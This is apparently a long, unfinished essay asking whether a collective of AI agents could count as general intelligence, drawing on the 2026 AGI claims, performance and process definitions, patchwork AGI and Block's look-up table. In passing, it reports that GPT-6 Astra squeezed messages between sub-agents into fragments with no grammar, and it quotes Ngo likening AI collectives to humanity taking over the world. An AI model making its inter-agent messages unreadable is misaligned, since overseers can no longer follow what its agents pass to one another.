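# Would a collective of AI agents that performs like AGI count as general intelligence, and does the label matter for policy?

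## What is being asked, and what these systems are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do, though no definition is generally accepted. Much of the AI now in use combines several parts: trained models, software tools, and sometimes teams of AI agents whose work is combined into a single answer. Such a system may eventually perform as people expect AGI to. The first question is whether it would then be a general intelligence or only resemble one. The second, a policy question, is whether law, economics and public expectations should depend on how it is classified.

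### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words “Welcome to the AGI era,” but he hedged the claim. According to Fried (2026), in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra fits the definition. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) reports him saying that he had once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment, but it came in bits and pieces, and that it is “reasonable” to call Astra the first AGI. When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a “mission concept or spiritual concept,” according to a news report reproduced in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

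His colleagues had other answers. Hu Zhe counts three answers within ten days in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu about why people still refuse to call such a strong model AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had covered 80% of the distance. Brockman's welcome was the third.

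On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that “AGI has arrived”. *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (Duprey, 2026) gives the full post, which also mentions the 100,000 or so Nvidia processors behind Astra and the 400,000 due to come online next. Huang was answering Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town “the birthplace of AGI” (The Next Web, 2026). Eleven days earlier, on an earnings call, Huang had called such milestones “kind of senseless”.

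It was also Huang's second such announcement of the year. He made the first in March, when he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Kahn (2026) noted in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that recent research papers still put AGI in the future. Within six months, Huang had used the term in connection with a crowd of agents and then with one model. He sells the chips and Brockman sells the model, which is a good reason to ask both for evidence but doesn't prove either of them wrong.

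Critics objected to the lack of a definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered “no evidence and no definitions”. The consultancy Forrester quotes Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* but takes the other side, complaining that independent critics keep changing the criteria for AGI. Two Australian researchers expressed doubts in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney questioned one of OpenAI's descriptions of AGI, systems “generally smarter than humans”, asking which humans OpenAI meant, at which tasks, and with which tools, memory or other scaffolding.

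The fullest reply came on 10 September in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society, a research association with its own conference and journal, pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. It then compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. One of these is a list of ten tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Nobody has yet directly tested Astra for some of the abilities on the society's list. The society's objection shows that nobody can check the claims as Brockman and Huang made them, but it leaves open whether Astra would meet some definition they might have chosen.

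Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed what the society, writing on 10 September, called a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it. The society's reply warned against crediting Astra with work that several systems had done together. A defender of the AGI claim could accept this warning and credit the systems as a group. The question would then be whether the group has general intelligence, even if no single model in it does.

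Deciding whether a collective of agents counts as general intelligence does not by itself settle any policy question. Someone could deny that it does and still want regulators to treat it as strictly as AGI because of what it can do, or call it AGI and still want the term kept out of statutes. The classification is urgent only for people who want the label itself to trigger something, such as a legal duty or a payment under a contract. Relying on the label in this way is risky while definitions differ. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* the computer scientist Pei Wang says that a regulation to fit all of them is “simply impossible”, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute notes that a change of definition could change how a policy applies.

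### From a model to a collective system

A *model* is a single trained network. GPT-6 Astra, for example, takes in text or images and outputs text or commands. An *agent* is a model set up to work on a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. In a demonstration that Fried describes, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. Each of these jobs is a loop in which the model outputs a command, software runs it and returns the result, and the model outputs the next command.

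The software that runs this loop is the *harness*, or scaffold. It gives a model memory, tools and a way to continue its work. Memory can be as simple as a file. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that letting a model write notes on a scratchpad and read them back later has gone “unreasonably far”, though two years earlier people in the field thought they needed very long inputs. The choice of harness can change a result a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. More scaffolding does not always help. Brockman reports that some of the written instructions OpenAI's staff had built up for earlier models now make Astra perform worse, and he compares such scaffolding to training wheels.

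An *orchestrator* splits a task, assigns the parts to other components and combines the results. It can be a few lines of ordinary code or a capable model. Huxiu relays an engineering team's account of using Astra in a product to direct a group of sub-agents. After the team limited the length of messages, Astra compressed the messages between the agents into fragments without spaces or grammar, which nobody had taught it to do.

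A *collective system* is any set of AI components or agents whose joint output someone presents or uses as the work of one system. This definition is broad. Today's language models can call on other computational modules to cover their weak spots, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, so most commercial assistants are collective to a small degree. The interesting cases stand out for how capable their parts are on their own and who owns those parts.

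### Three kinds of collective

In a *routed product*, one company puts a single interface in front of many narrow specialists and sends each request to whichever of them can handle it. A specialist that reads scanned receipts, for example, cannot write a letter. Partial versions are common. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, but both models were broad. The leading assistants of late 2026 mostly rely instead on a broad model that calls narrow tools when it needs them.

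A *team of copies* is many instances of one broadly capable model running at the same time. Each copy works on its own part of the task and keeps its own notes, and an orchestrator, often another copy, combines their work. The best-known teams of agents in late 2026 are of this kind.

The copies in such a team are not narrow, and any of them could in principle take over another's job. The team mainly adds labour, in the form of more attempts at once, more hours of work packed into a day, and copies that check one another's mistakes. It may well reach results that no single copy would reach in any reasonable time. But this is little evidence about whether many narrow skills can add up to a general one, because every member was broad from the start. People who cite these teams as proof that general intelligence can arise from limited parts, and people who dismiss them as mere bundles of tricks,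 both wrongly treat the members as narrow.

An *open network* consists of agents that belong to different people and firms, run on different models and interact without a common designer. In late 2026, such networks exist only in a loose, early form. Many people run their own agents, with OpenClaw the best-known example, and in March TechSpot reported that Huang imagined agents running digital communities by themselves. The components therefore exist, but what Google DeepMind researchers call patchwork AGI, general ability that the network has and no single member does, is still a forecast.

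### Where the term came from, and two ways to define it

The researcher Mark Gubrud used the phrase “advanced artificial general intelligence” in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security, but hardly anyone noticed. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in nearly any industrial or military operation, though they need not be modelled on the brain. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled “Real AI”. Goertzel thought that title too controversial, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested “Artificial General Intelligence” instead. Mitchell explains the phrase's appeal as a reaction to projects like the chess computer Deep Blue, which had mastered only one task. The AI researcher Joanna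 Bryson remembers it as “a pejorative” for everybody who worked on such tasks. People who used the phrase were contrasting general intelligence with a single narrow system, and they do not seem to have worried about whether a large enough bundle of narrow systems would deserve the name.

That gap allows two kinds of definition. A *performance definition* looks only at what a system accomplishes. OpenAI's charter, for example, uses the term for “highly autonomous systems” that do better than people at most work of economic value. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that are also based on what an AI can do and deliberately set aside how it does it. Brockman took the same view when he spoke to Stratechery. He considers whether memory sits in the network's weights or on a scratchpad one of the “details”, and cares about whether the system learns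 from its user and adapts as one would expect a real AI to.

A *process definition* also requires a certain inner organisation or way of learning. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet reason better. François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, similarly defines intelligence as skill at efficiently learning what nobody has taught you. Here the two kinds of definition overlap somewhat, because an examiner can measure from outside how quickly a system learns a new game.

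A performance definition gives no reason to exclude a collective merely for being a collective, but a process definition may well. Applying either definition also requires separating how general a system is from how good it is, a distinction Musser takes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but, in Agüera y Arcas's view, already general. A collective could likewise be mediocre at every office task or excellent at only a few.

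### An office assistant made of 40 models

Real systems mix all these features, so an invented example makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose a company sells an office assistant that has a single chat window but runs on 40 specialist models and an orchestrator. One specialist reads invoices, another drafts letters, and others translate, keep calendars or work on spreadsheets. None can do another's job. A user asks the assistant to move Thursday's meeting with the supplier in Lisbon, write to them in Portuguese to explain why, and put their new quote into the cost forecast. The orchestrator splits this request into tasks. It gets a free date from the calendar model, passes the date to the model that drafts letters, sends the draft to be translated, and gives the quote to the spreadsheet model. Then it checks that the results agree and returns one reply in a consistent tone.

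Over months of ordinary work, the users cannot tell this assistant from a single capable system. Some have used a rival product that runs on one broad model, and they find no difference in what the two can do.

The assistant is a cleaner case than anything on the market. It has a single owner, unlike an open network, and its specialists are narrow, unlike the members of a team of copies. But the orchestrator may itself need a good deal of broad understanding to take any request an office can produce, see what it involves and judge whether the results fit together. If it does, the 40 specialists begin to look like the tools of one general model. The description above does not specify how much the orchestrator understands, so two people who disagree about whether the assistant is a general intelligence may be picturing different orchestrators.

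## The case for counting a collective as general intelligence

Users of the invented office assistant cannot tell its 40 specialists and orchestrator from one broadly capable model. Anyone who concludes that the assistant is a general intelligence is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. A system is generally intelligent if it performs well enough on a wide enough range of cognitive tasks.
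2. A collective of AI components can perform that well on that range of tasks.
3. Having separate components does not disqualify a system.

The last premise is needed because many people who judge intelligence by performance treat performance only as evidence, which other facts can outweigh. To persuade them, a defender of the collective has to show that being made of many parts is not one of those facts. If general intelligence is nothing more than performance, the premise is unnecessary, because it cannot matter how many parts produce the performance.

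### Judging by performance

Alan Turing's 1950 test is the oldest support for judging intelligence by performance. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. The questions can be about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move.

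Turing also limited the game to digital computers. He wanted to allow every engineering technique, even one whose builders could not explain how their machine worked, but he had to exclude human beings. He set no limit on how many programs the computers could run, and his account of computers suggests that the number makes no difference to the game. With enough storage and speed, one digital computer can imitate any other machine that moves through distinct states. The assistant's 40 specialists and its orchestrator could therefore all run on one large computer, and the interrogator would receive the same replies as from 41 separate computers.

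That does not mean Turing's paper supports the case for collective intelligence. As the philosopher Kenny Easwaran pointed out in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Turing's idea of universality concerns computation, and his paper uses the word "intelligence" only once apart from the title. Turing asked whether machines can think, found the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and replaced it with the imitation game.

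OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by work instead of conversation. The definition easily allows for a collective, since the "highly autonomous systems" it describes can have any number of parts. The office assistant might still fail it, because an assistant that acts only on request is hardly autonomous, and office work is only part of the work at which AGI would have to outperform people. The charter is still the usual reference for OpenAI's view, although heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that Altman published new principles in 2026 that give AGI less weight.

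Google DeepMind researchers gave the most detailed performance definition in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). They compared nine earlier definitions, including Turing's and OpenAI's. They liked that OpenAI's definition doesn't depend on how a system works, but objected to its reliance on economic value. They argued that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear market value, and that a system creates economic value only once somebody deploys it. Laws or public attitudes may prevent deployment for reasons unrelated to the system's abilities.

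Their own proposal is based on six principles. The first is to judge capabilities, not processes, so a system does not have to think like a person or be conscious to qualify. They rate performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The grid below shows their levels with some of their examples, which date from September 2023.

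| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
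| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet |

A system must meet the standard on most cognitive tasks to reach a level in the general column, so a few brilliant skills cannot make up for many poor ones. Morris and colleagues also require it to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help, because nobody can prepare a system for every possible use. This requirement is hard for the office assistant to meet, because if its 40 specialists never change, it cannot handle a request that none of them covers.

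The grid's entry for Mechanical Turk is more encouraging for defenders of collectives. Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where clients give small tasks to a crowd of human workers, and Morris and colleagues list it as general, though not as AI. They seem to accept that a crowd can be general, although every worker in this crowd is already a general intelligence.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid for treating generality as a choice between narrow and general. Their own scale, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has several levels of generality, which an agent reaches by succeeding in domains that call for different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work. A graded scale suits collectives better because a company can add specialist agents one at a time, and no single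 addition would turn its product from narrow to general. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks a test should include and what share a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that no institution has a fixed procedure for revising the levels, and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to Google DeepMind, which devised the levels.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argue that current language models already have general intelligence. People infer one another's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, and the evidence builds up even though no single test is decisive. Chen and colleagues want machines to be judged the same way. They also don't require autonomy, so something that only answers questions, like the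 Oracle of Delphi, could still be intelligent. On their view, waiting for requests does not count against the office assistant. Their article concerns language models, but their standard applies equally well to a collective.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked that standard in the discussion at Daily Nous. He argues that a look-up table containing a suitable reply to everything anyone could type would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. When people infer intelligence from someone's behaviour, they also rely on knowing that a human brain produced it without outside help. Vannacci (2026) made a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, published in *Nature*. He argues that the known mechanism that generates a language model's text already explains its behaviour, so we don't need to infer intelligence as well.

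Maudlin's table refutes the claim that performance is all there is to general intelligence, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that performance is good evidence of it. Maudlin grants that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, so nobody will build a system that passes in this way. He replies that language models have since shown how an unintelligent system can manage with far less, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Vannacci's standard seems too strict, because people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained how a brain produces speech. The first premise is therefore safest in a weaker form: broad and reliable performance, including on tasks that the builders did not prepare for, is strong evidence of general intelligence.

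### How a collective could cover the range

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler described how a collection of limited systems could have general abilities. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, such as translation or engineering design, that call on one another, and he named this model Comprehensive AI Services. He would be inclined to say that general AI exists once a coordinated pool of services can do theoretical physics and biomedical research, discuss AI tasks with a user, design spacecraft and self-driving cars, and automate the development of further AI.

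Such a pool needs a way to find the right service for each task. Drexler pictures a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region of it, like a tile on a floor. Software could represent both the task and every service as a list of numbers, or vector, and compare them by cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *s*) = (*q* · *s*) / (|*q*| |*s*|)

Here *q* is the vector for the task and *s* is the vector for a service. In a space with many dimensions, two vectors picked at random will almost always score close to 0, so a score well above 0 indicates a good match. Drexler cites a search algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor.

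Some requests to Drexler's pool will fall outside what its existing specialists cover. These go to a slower service that trains a new specialist, backed by services that carry out AI research and can design a new kind of system. The pool could therefore meet the requirement to learn new skills by adding members, even if its existing members never change.

The matching works only if the software has represented the request correctly. A message about a meeting, a letter and a cost forecast has no nearest tile until something has split it up, so the pool needs a capable orchestrator as much as the office assistant does. Drexler also expected specialised systems to prevail. He found it hard to imagine a single system generalising over the whole range of human knowledge, but large language models have since gone a long way in that direction. This counts against his forecast of how broad abilities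 would arrive, but not against his claim that a pool with such abilities would amount to general intelligence.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply Drexler's idea to networks of AI agents. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that AGI may appear in such a network before any single agent reaches it.

The process starts with agents whose skills complement each other because they differ in training, tools and harnesses. A harness that helps an agent in one field may make it worse in others. Cost also encourages specialisation, because a business with a simple task will seldom pay for the most capable model when a cheaper one is good enough. The agents then route each task to the one with the greatest skill or the right tools. If no agent can do the task alone, one of them splits or reframes it until several can do it together.

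Agents from different makers can cooperate like this only if they share protocols. Tomašev and colleagues point to the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, Google's standard for communication between agents. Such standards let an agent find and use skills that its designer never gave it. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as progress in individual agents' skills.

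How fast this happens depends on transaction costs, meaning the money and effort it takes to put agents to work. While these costs are high, few agents work together. If common standards bring them close to zero, many more could start working together very quickly. General ability might then build up gradually, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator if agents can buy skills from one another. Tomašev and colleagues worry that people might not notice at first, which is one reason they want rules for markets of agents in place beforehand.

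Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines everything into a summary. They argue that the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can.

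This leaves much to the agents' judgement, as an invented example shows. Suppose C finds that revenue rose from €40 million to €46 million, and D calculates growth of 15%. B finds a news report that the company bought a competitor during the year, and the competitor brought in €5 million of the new revenue. Without the purchase, growth was only 2.5%. The system has all the facts, but the summary will mislead readers unless D or A connects the purchase to the growth figure. Being able to search, read documents and run code does not by itself enable an agent to see why one fact matters to another.

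The example is also far from general. B, C and D differ largely in their tools, and one capable model with all the tools might write the report alone. Even a group that needs all its members has shown only one compound skill. To support the second premise, a network would have to form new teams for many unrelated tasks, and Tomašev and colleagues require that breadth before they would call it AGI.

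Their hypothesis is also less secure than when they proposed it. They could still say then that no individual model came close to the full range of human abilities, and that most could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Models now do much better. If a single model becomes general first, as Brockman believes GPT-6 Astra has, AGI will not have arrived as a patchwork. Collectives could still be generally intelligent, but their members might be too.

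### Whether having parts matters

Human minds have parts as well. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as a society of small processes, which he called agents, each too simple to need any intelligence of its own. When a child stacks blocks, for example, an agent called Builder switches on other agents that find a block, pick it up and put it on the tower. Builder can't build a tower alone, but it can with the agents it controls. Minsky thought an explanation of intelligence had to end in parts that lack it, since otherwise the intelligence of the parts would remain unexplained.

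His theory was speculative, but the third premise needs only the claim that a brain has specialised parts. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, rely on that claim when they recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools and modules. They admit that a model will therefore seem more intelligent with a better harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

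The comparison with the brain shows only that narrow parts do not by themselves rule out general intelligence, and that their arrangement matters. It does not show that every assembly qualifies, since a calculator, a spell checker and a chess program on the same laptop do not add up to a mind.

Another doubt is whether a collective is a single thing that could be intelligent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss this for human groups in *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, a group is an agent if it has something like beliefs and aims and acts on them fairly consistently. Its beliefs can differ from those of its members.

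Suppose three models vote on a supplier's offer, which is acceptable only if the price is within budget and delivery will be on time. The first model finds that both conditions hold. The second approves of the price but expects late delivery, and the third expects on-time delivery but finds the price too high. Two of the three therefore approve of the price and two expect on-time delivery, yet two would reject the offer. To be consistent, the group must either accept an offer that most of its members would reject or deny something that most of them believe.

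A group with a procedure for settling such conflicts has, in a sense, a view of its own. Tomašev and colleagues, citing List and Pettit, suggest that AI agents could form group agents, as people do in corporations. The office assistant's orchestrator follows a simple version of such a procedure when it checks that the specialists' results agree. This helps make the assistant one system, but it doesn't make the assistant general, because a group agent can have a narrow purpose, as a chess club does.

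An open market of AI agents may have no common aims or beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues call AGI in such an economy a “state of affairs” and deny that it is an entity. Drexler similarly writes that the general capacity in his model “is not itself a thing or an agent”. Both could say that there is general intelligence in the market, much as there is wealth in a city, without calling the market *a* general intelligence. That description better fits a product with one orchestrator and one consistent set of answers.

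*AGIs as collectives*, a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes a third kind of system, the collective AGI. Drexler's services specialise, as do the modules inside a single trained network, but the members of a collective AGI are each generally intelligent, resemble one another and can exchange roles. They may even start as copies. Ngo suggests that it might be useful to think of them together as one AGI, and compares them to humanity in its effect on chimpanzees. It took millions of people building up a shared culture to take over the world, because no single human was clever enough to do it. This kind of collective is the easiest to defend as a general intelligence, but like any team of copies, it is little help in judging the office assistant.

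A commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and many, but proposed a test to make the distinction clearer. If someone cut every cable between two parts of a system and both parts kept working towards goals, they were already two AIs. By this test, a team of copies is many AIs, because either half could continue its work. The office assistant looks more like a single AI, because its specialists would sit idle without the orchestrator.

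### The company analogy

Defenders of collectives often compare them with companies. Drexler observes that organisations already have superhuman abilities. A company can design, finance and build an airliner, which no one person could do. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI collectives to have some advantages over human ones. Agents can exchange information much faster than people, copies of the same model are less likely to work at cross purposes, and one coordinator can deal with every member directly instead of through layers of managers.

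A company's employees are already general intelligences, which weakens the analogy. When a customer wants something that no job description covers, an accountant can call a lawyer, read up on customs rules and improvise. Much of a company's flexibility probably comes from people doing this. If every employee were helpless outside a single speciality, the first unusual order might stop the business. The analogy is therefore good support for counting Ngo's collectives as general intelligence, but weak support for counting the office assistant.

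A similar problem arises when a network of agents hires people for jobs it cannot do. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the people do only narrow or physical tasks while the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work. Turing would have excluded such a network from his imitation game because it includes people.

A defender can answer that the company shows that separate, loosely connected members can have a joint ability that none of them has alone, while the brain shows that parts without general intelligence can make up a whole that has it. But the office assistant's parts are both narrow and loosely connected, and there is no familiar example of general intelligence arising from such parts. The parts of a brain grow and learn together and are far more closely connected than models that pass one another messages.

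The best reply is that if the assistant really performs as broadly as a person, something must account for that breadth. The orchestrator may have a broad understanding and use the specialists as tools. In that case the system contains a general intelligence, and the only dispute is about which part to credit for it. Or the orchestrator may be as narrow as the specialists, and the breadth comes from how the parts work together. In that case narrow parts have produced generality. Either way, someone who accepts broad performance as strong evidence of general intelligence would find it hard to deny that there is general intelligence somewhere in the assistant.

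This reply is strong, but it assumes that the performance is that broad, which the assistant's users cannot know. They have seen only months of ordinary office work, which is a small part of what people can do and exactly what the company built the 40 specialists to handle. Morris and colleagues would let testers keep adding tasks, including some that require a new skill. A tester could explain the rules of an unfamiliar card game and ask the assistant to play, or ask it to plan a funeral for a family whose two sides don't speak to each other. If it could handle such requests, perhaps by training a 41st specialist, there would be a good case for calling it a general intelligence. If it kept failing because they fell outside every specialist's abilities, it would be what Kilov calls an “archipelago of experts”, and the users would not have discovered this through their daily work.

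## The case that many skills are not one intelligence

Harder tests would show whether the office assistant can handle requests that none of its 40 specialists covers. Some critics think a system could have any number of skills, and do well even on these tests, without being intelligent. They think intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers or how it acquired its skills. These critics were not writing about products like the office assistant, but their arguments easily apply to a collection of narrow specialists.

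### A machine that only looks up its answers

Tim Maudlin's look-up table resembles a famous earlier machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block wanted to refute the view that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. So he designed a machine that has this capacity but, he thought, plainly has no intelligence.

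Suppose a test lasts an hour, and the interrogator and the machine take turns typing one sentence each. People and machines can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers goes through them and keeps every conversation in which the replies to the interrogator make sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. They then record these conversations on tape.

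When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one of those and types its fourth sentence. It repeats this process until the hour is up.

Every reply makes sense because a programmer approved it in advance. But the machine only matches strings of letters, and Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is good at chess. Block infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind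 it, a view he calls psychologism.

The obvious difficulty is the machine's size. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's test takes 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

Each further sentence multiplies the total by 10¹⁵, so the tape grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A two-hour test would need 10³⁰⁰⁰ conversations. Block also describes a smaller version, in which the programmers write only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences then multiply the total, but that still leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies to write. By the interrogator's sixth sentence, the programmers would need more replies than there are atoms in the observable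 universe (roughly 10⁸⁰).

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, that alone would refute it. He also suggests ways to save space, such as a smaller vocabulary, but admits that they only delay the combinatorial explosion.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, denies that the table is obviously unintelligent. If scientists had a working computer model of a human mind, software could in principle convert it into a table of everything the model would say in an hour, without a programmer having to invent any replies. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original model with mental states should also credit the converted version. Block had already said that his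 machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by accident, because its processing would still be elementary. The two disagree about whether the computation used to make a table counts as the table's own thinking. Block probably has the stronger argument, because replaying a recording of someone's thoughts does not involve thinking them again.

As with Maudlin's table, the machine's size doesn't rescue performance as a definition of intelligence, but it does mean that performance tests can still provide evidence of it. According to McDermott, Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot hold that Turing needed his test to work only in the actual world, where nobody can build or search such a table. Any real system that passes a long and unpredictable test must therefore work out most of its answers from something vastly smaller than a list of them. Block considered a similar idea, which he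 credits to Daniel Dennett, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion. He replied that adding this condition on inner processing concedes his point. He is right, but a tester can accept this without having to look inside the machine, because physical limits enforce the condition.

This protection is only as good as the test. A table with 1,000 entries can pass a 1,000-question exam if its makers have seen the questions. Ordinary office work falls between such an exam and Block's open conversation, because requests vary widely but most resemble earlier ones. Each of the assistant's specialists can handle new examples of its own kind of task, which a table cannot do, but the company worked out which 40 kinds of task an office needs. Some of the intelligence that users see may therefore belong to the people who planned for their requests, as with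 Aunt Bertha's puns.

Block's argument does not imply that the assistant lacks intelligence just because it has many parts. He imagines Martians who behave like us but whose minds work quite differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He rules out one very crude kind of processing and admits he cannot say much about what intelligence requires.

### Doing more with less

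In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish capability, which is being able to perform a task, from intelligence, which is using a few general ideas to solve a broad range of problems. Their example is the inverse square law, by which the strength of something falls to a quarter when the distance from its source doubles. Physicists use it for gravity, electric charge and sound. Someone who understands the law in one field can apply it in another by analogy, with little modification.

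A pocket calculator contains many efficient procedures, but it cannot draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. More calculators would give more answers but would not add either ability. Krakauer and colleagues write that a gifted mathematician is "not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". Mathematicians may even be rather poor at calculating, but they can explain more and more with a modest set of ideas. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less", as opposed to "more with more", which means needing another piece of knowledge for every new problem.

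Their 2025 paper argues that large language models had not been shown to be intelligent in this sense, a judgement that may not hold for the models of late 2026. The argument applies more directly to the office assistant, which was deliberately assembled from separate parts. Suppose its invoice reader has learned to treat a total as unreliable if somebody typed it in before correcting one of the items. The same lesson would be useful in a cost forecast, but the invoice reader can't pass it on to the spreadsheet model. The company would have to train that model separately, whereas a person who had learned the lesson once could use it in both tasks.

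The philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human intelligence would fail this test too. He thinks human experts are themselves much like assemblages of calculators, so an "archipelago of experts", a great many isolated specialist modules, would be a general intelligence.

Kilov's best-known evidence comes from experiments that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980. Participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress, but whose army would set off mines if it all marched down one road. He splits the army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. Gick and Holyoak then asked participants how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that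 they meet at the tumour.

In one experiment, Gick and Holyoak gave participants this story as part of a memory task without telling them it might help. Only 3 of 15 came up with the converging rays, and perhaps only one of them had noticed the analogy. In another experiment without a hint, between 35% and 43% succeeded. When they told people to use the story as a hint, all of them solved the problem in one experiment and 76% found a complete or partial solution in another.

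Hints do not always help this much. Laura Novick and Holyoak taught students to solve a problem about arranging plants in a garden, then gave them problems with the same mathematical structure, about a marching band and packets of cookies. Even when the students knew exactly which numbers in the two problems corresponded, only 50–68% succeeded.

Kilov then argues that expertise is just as narrow:

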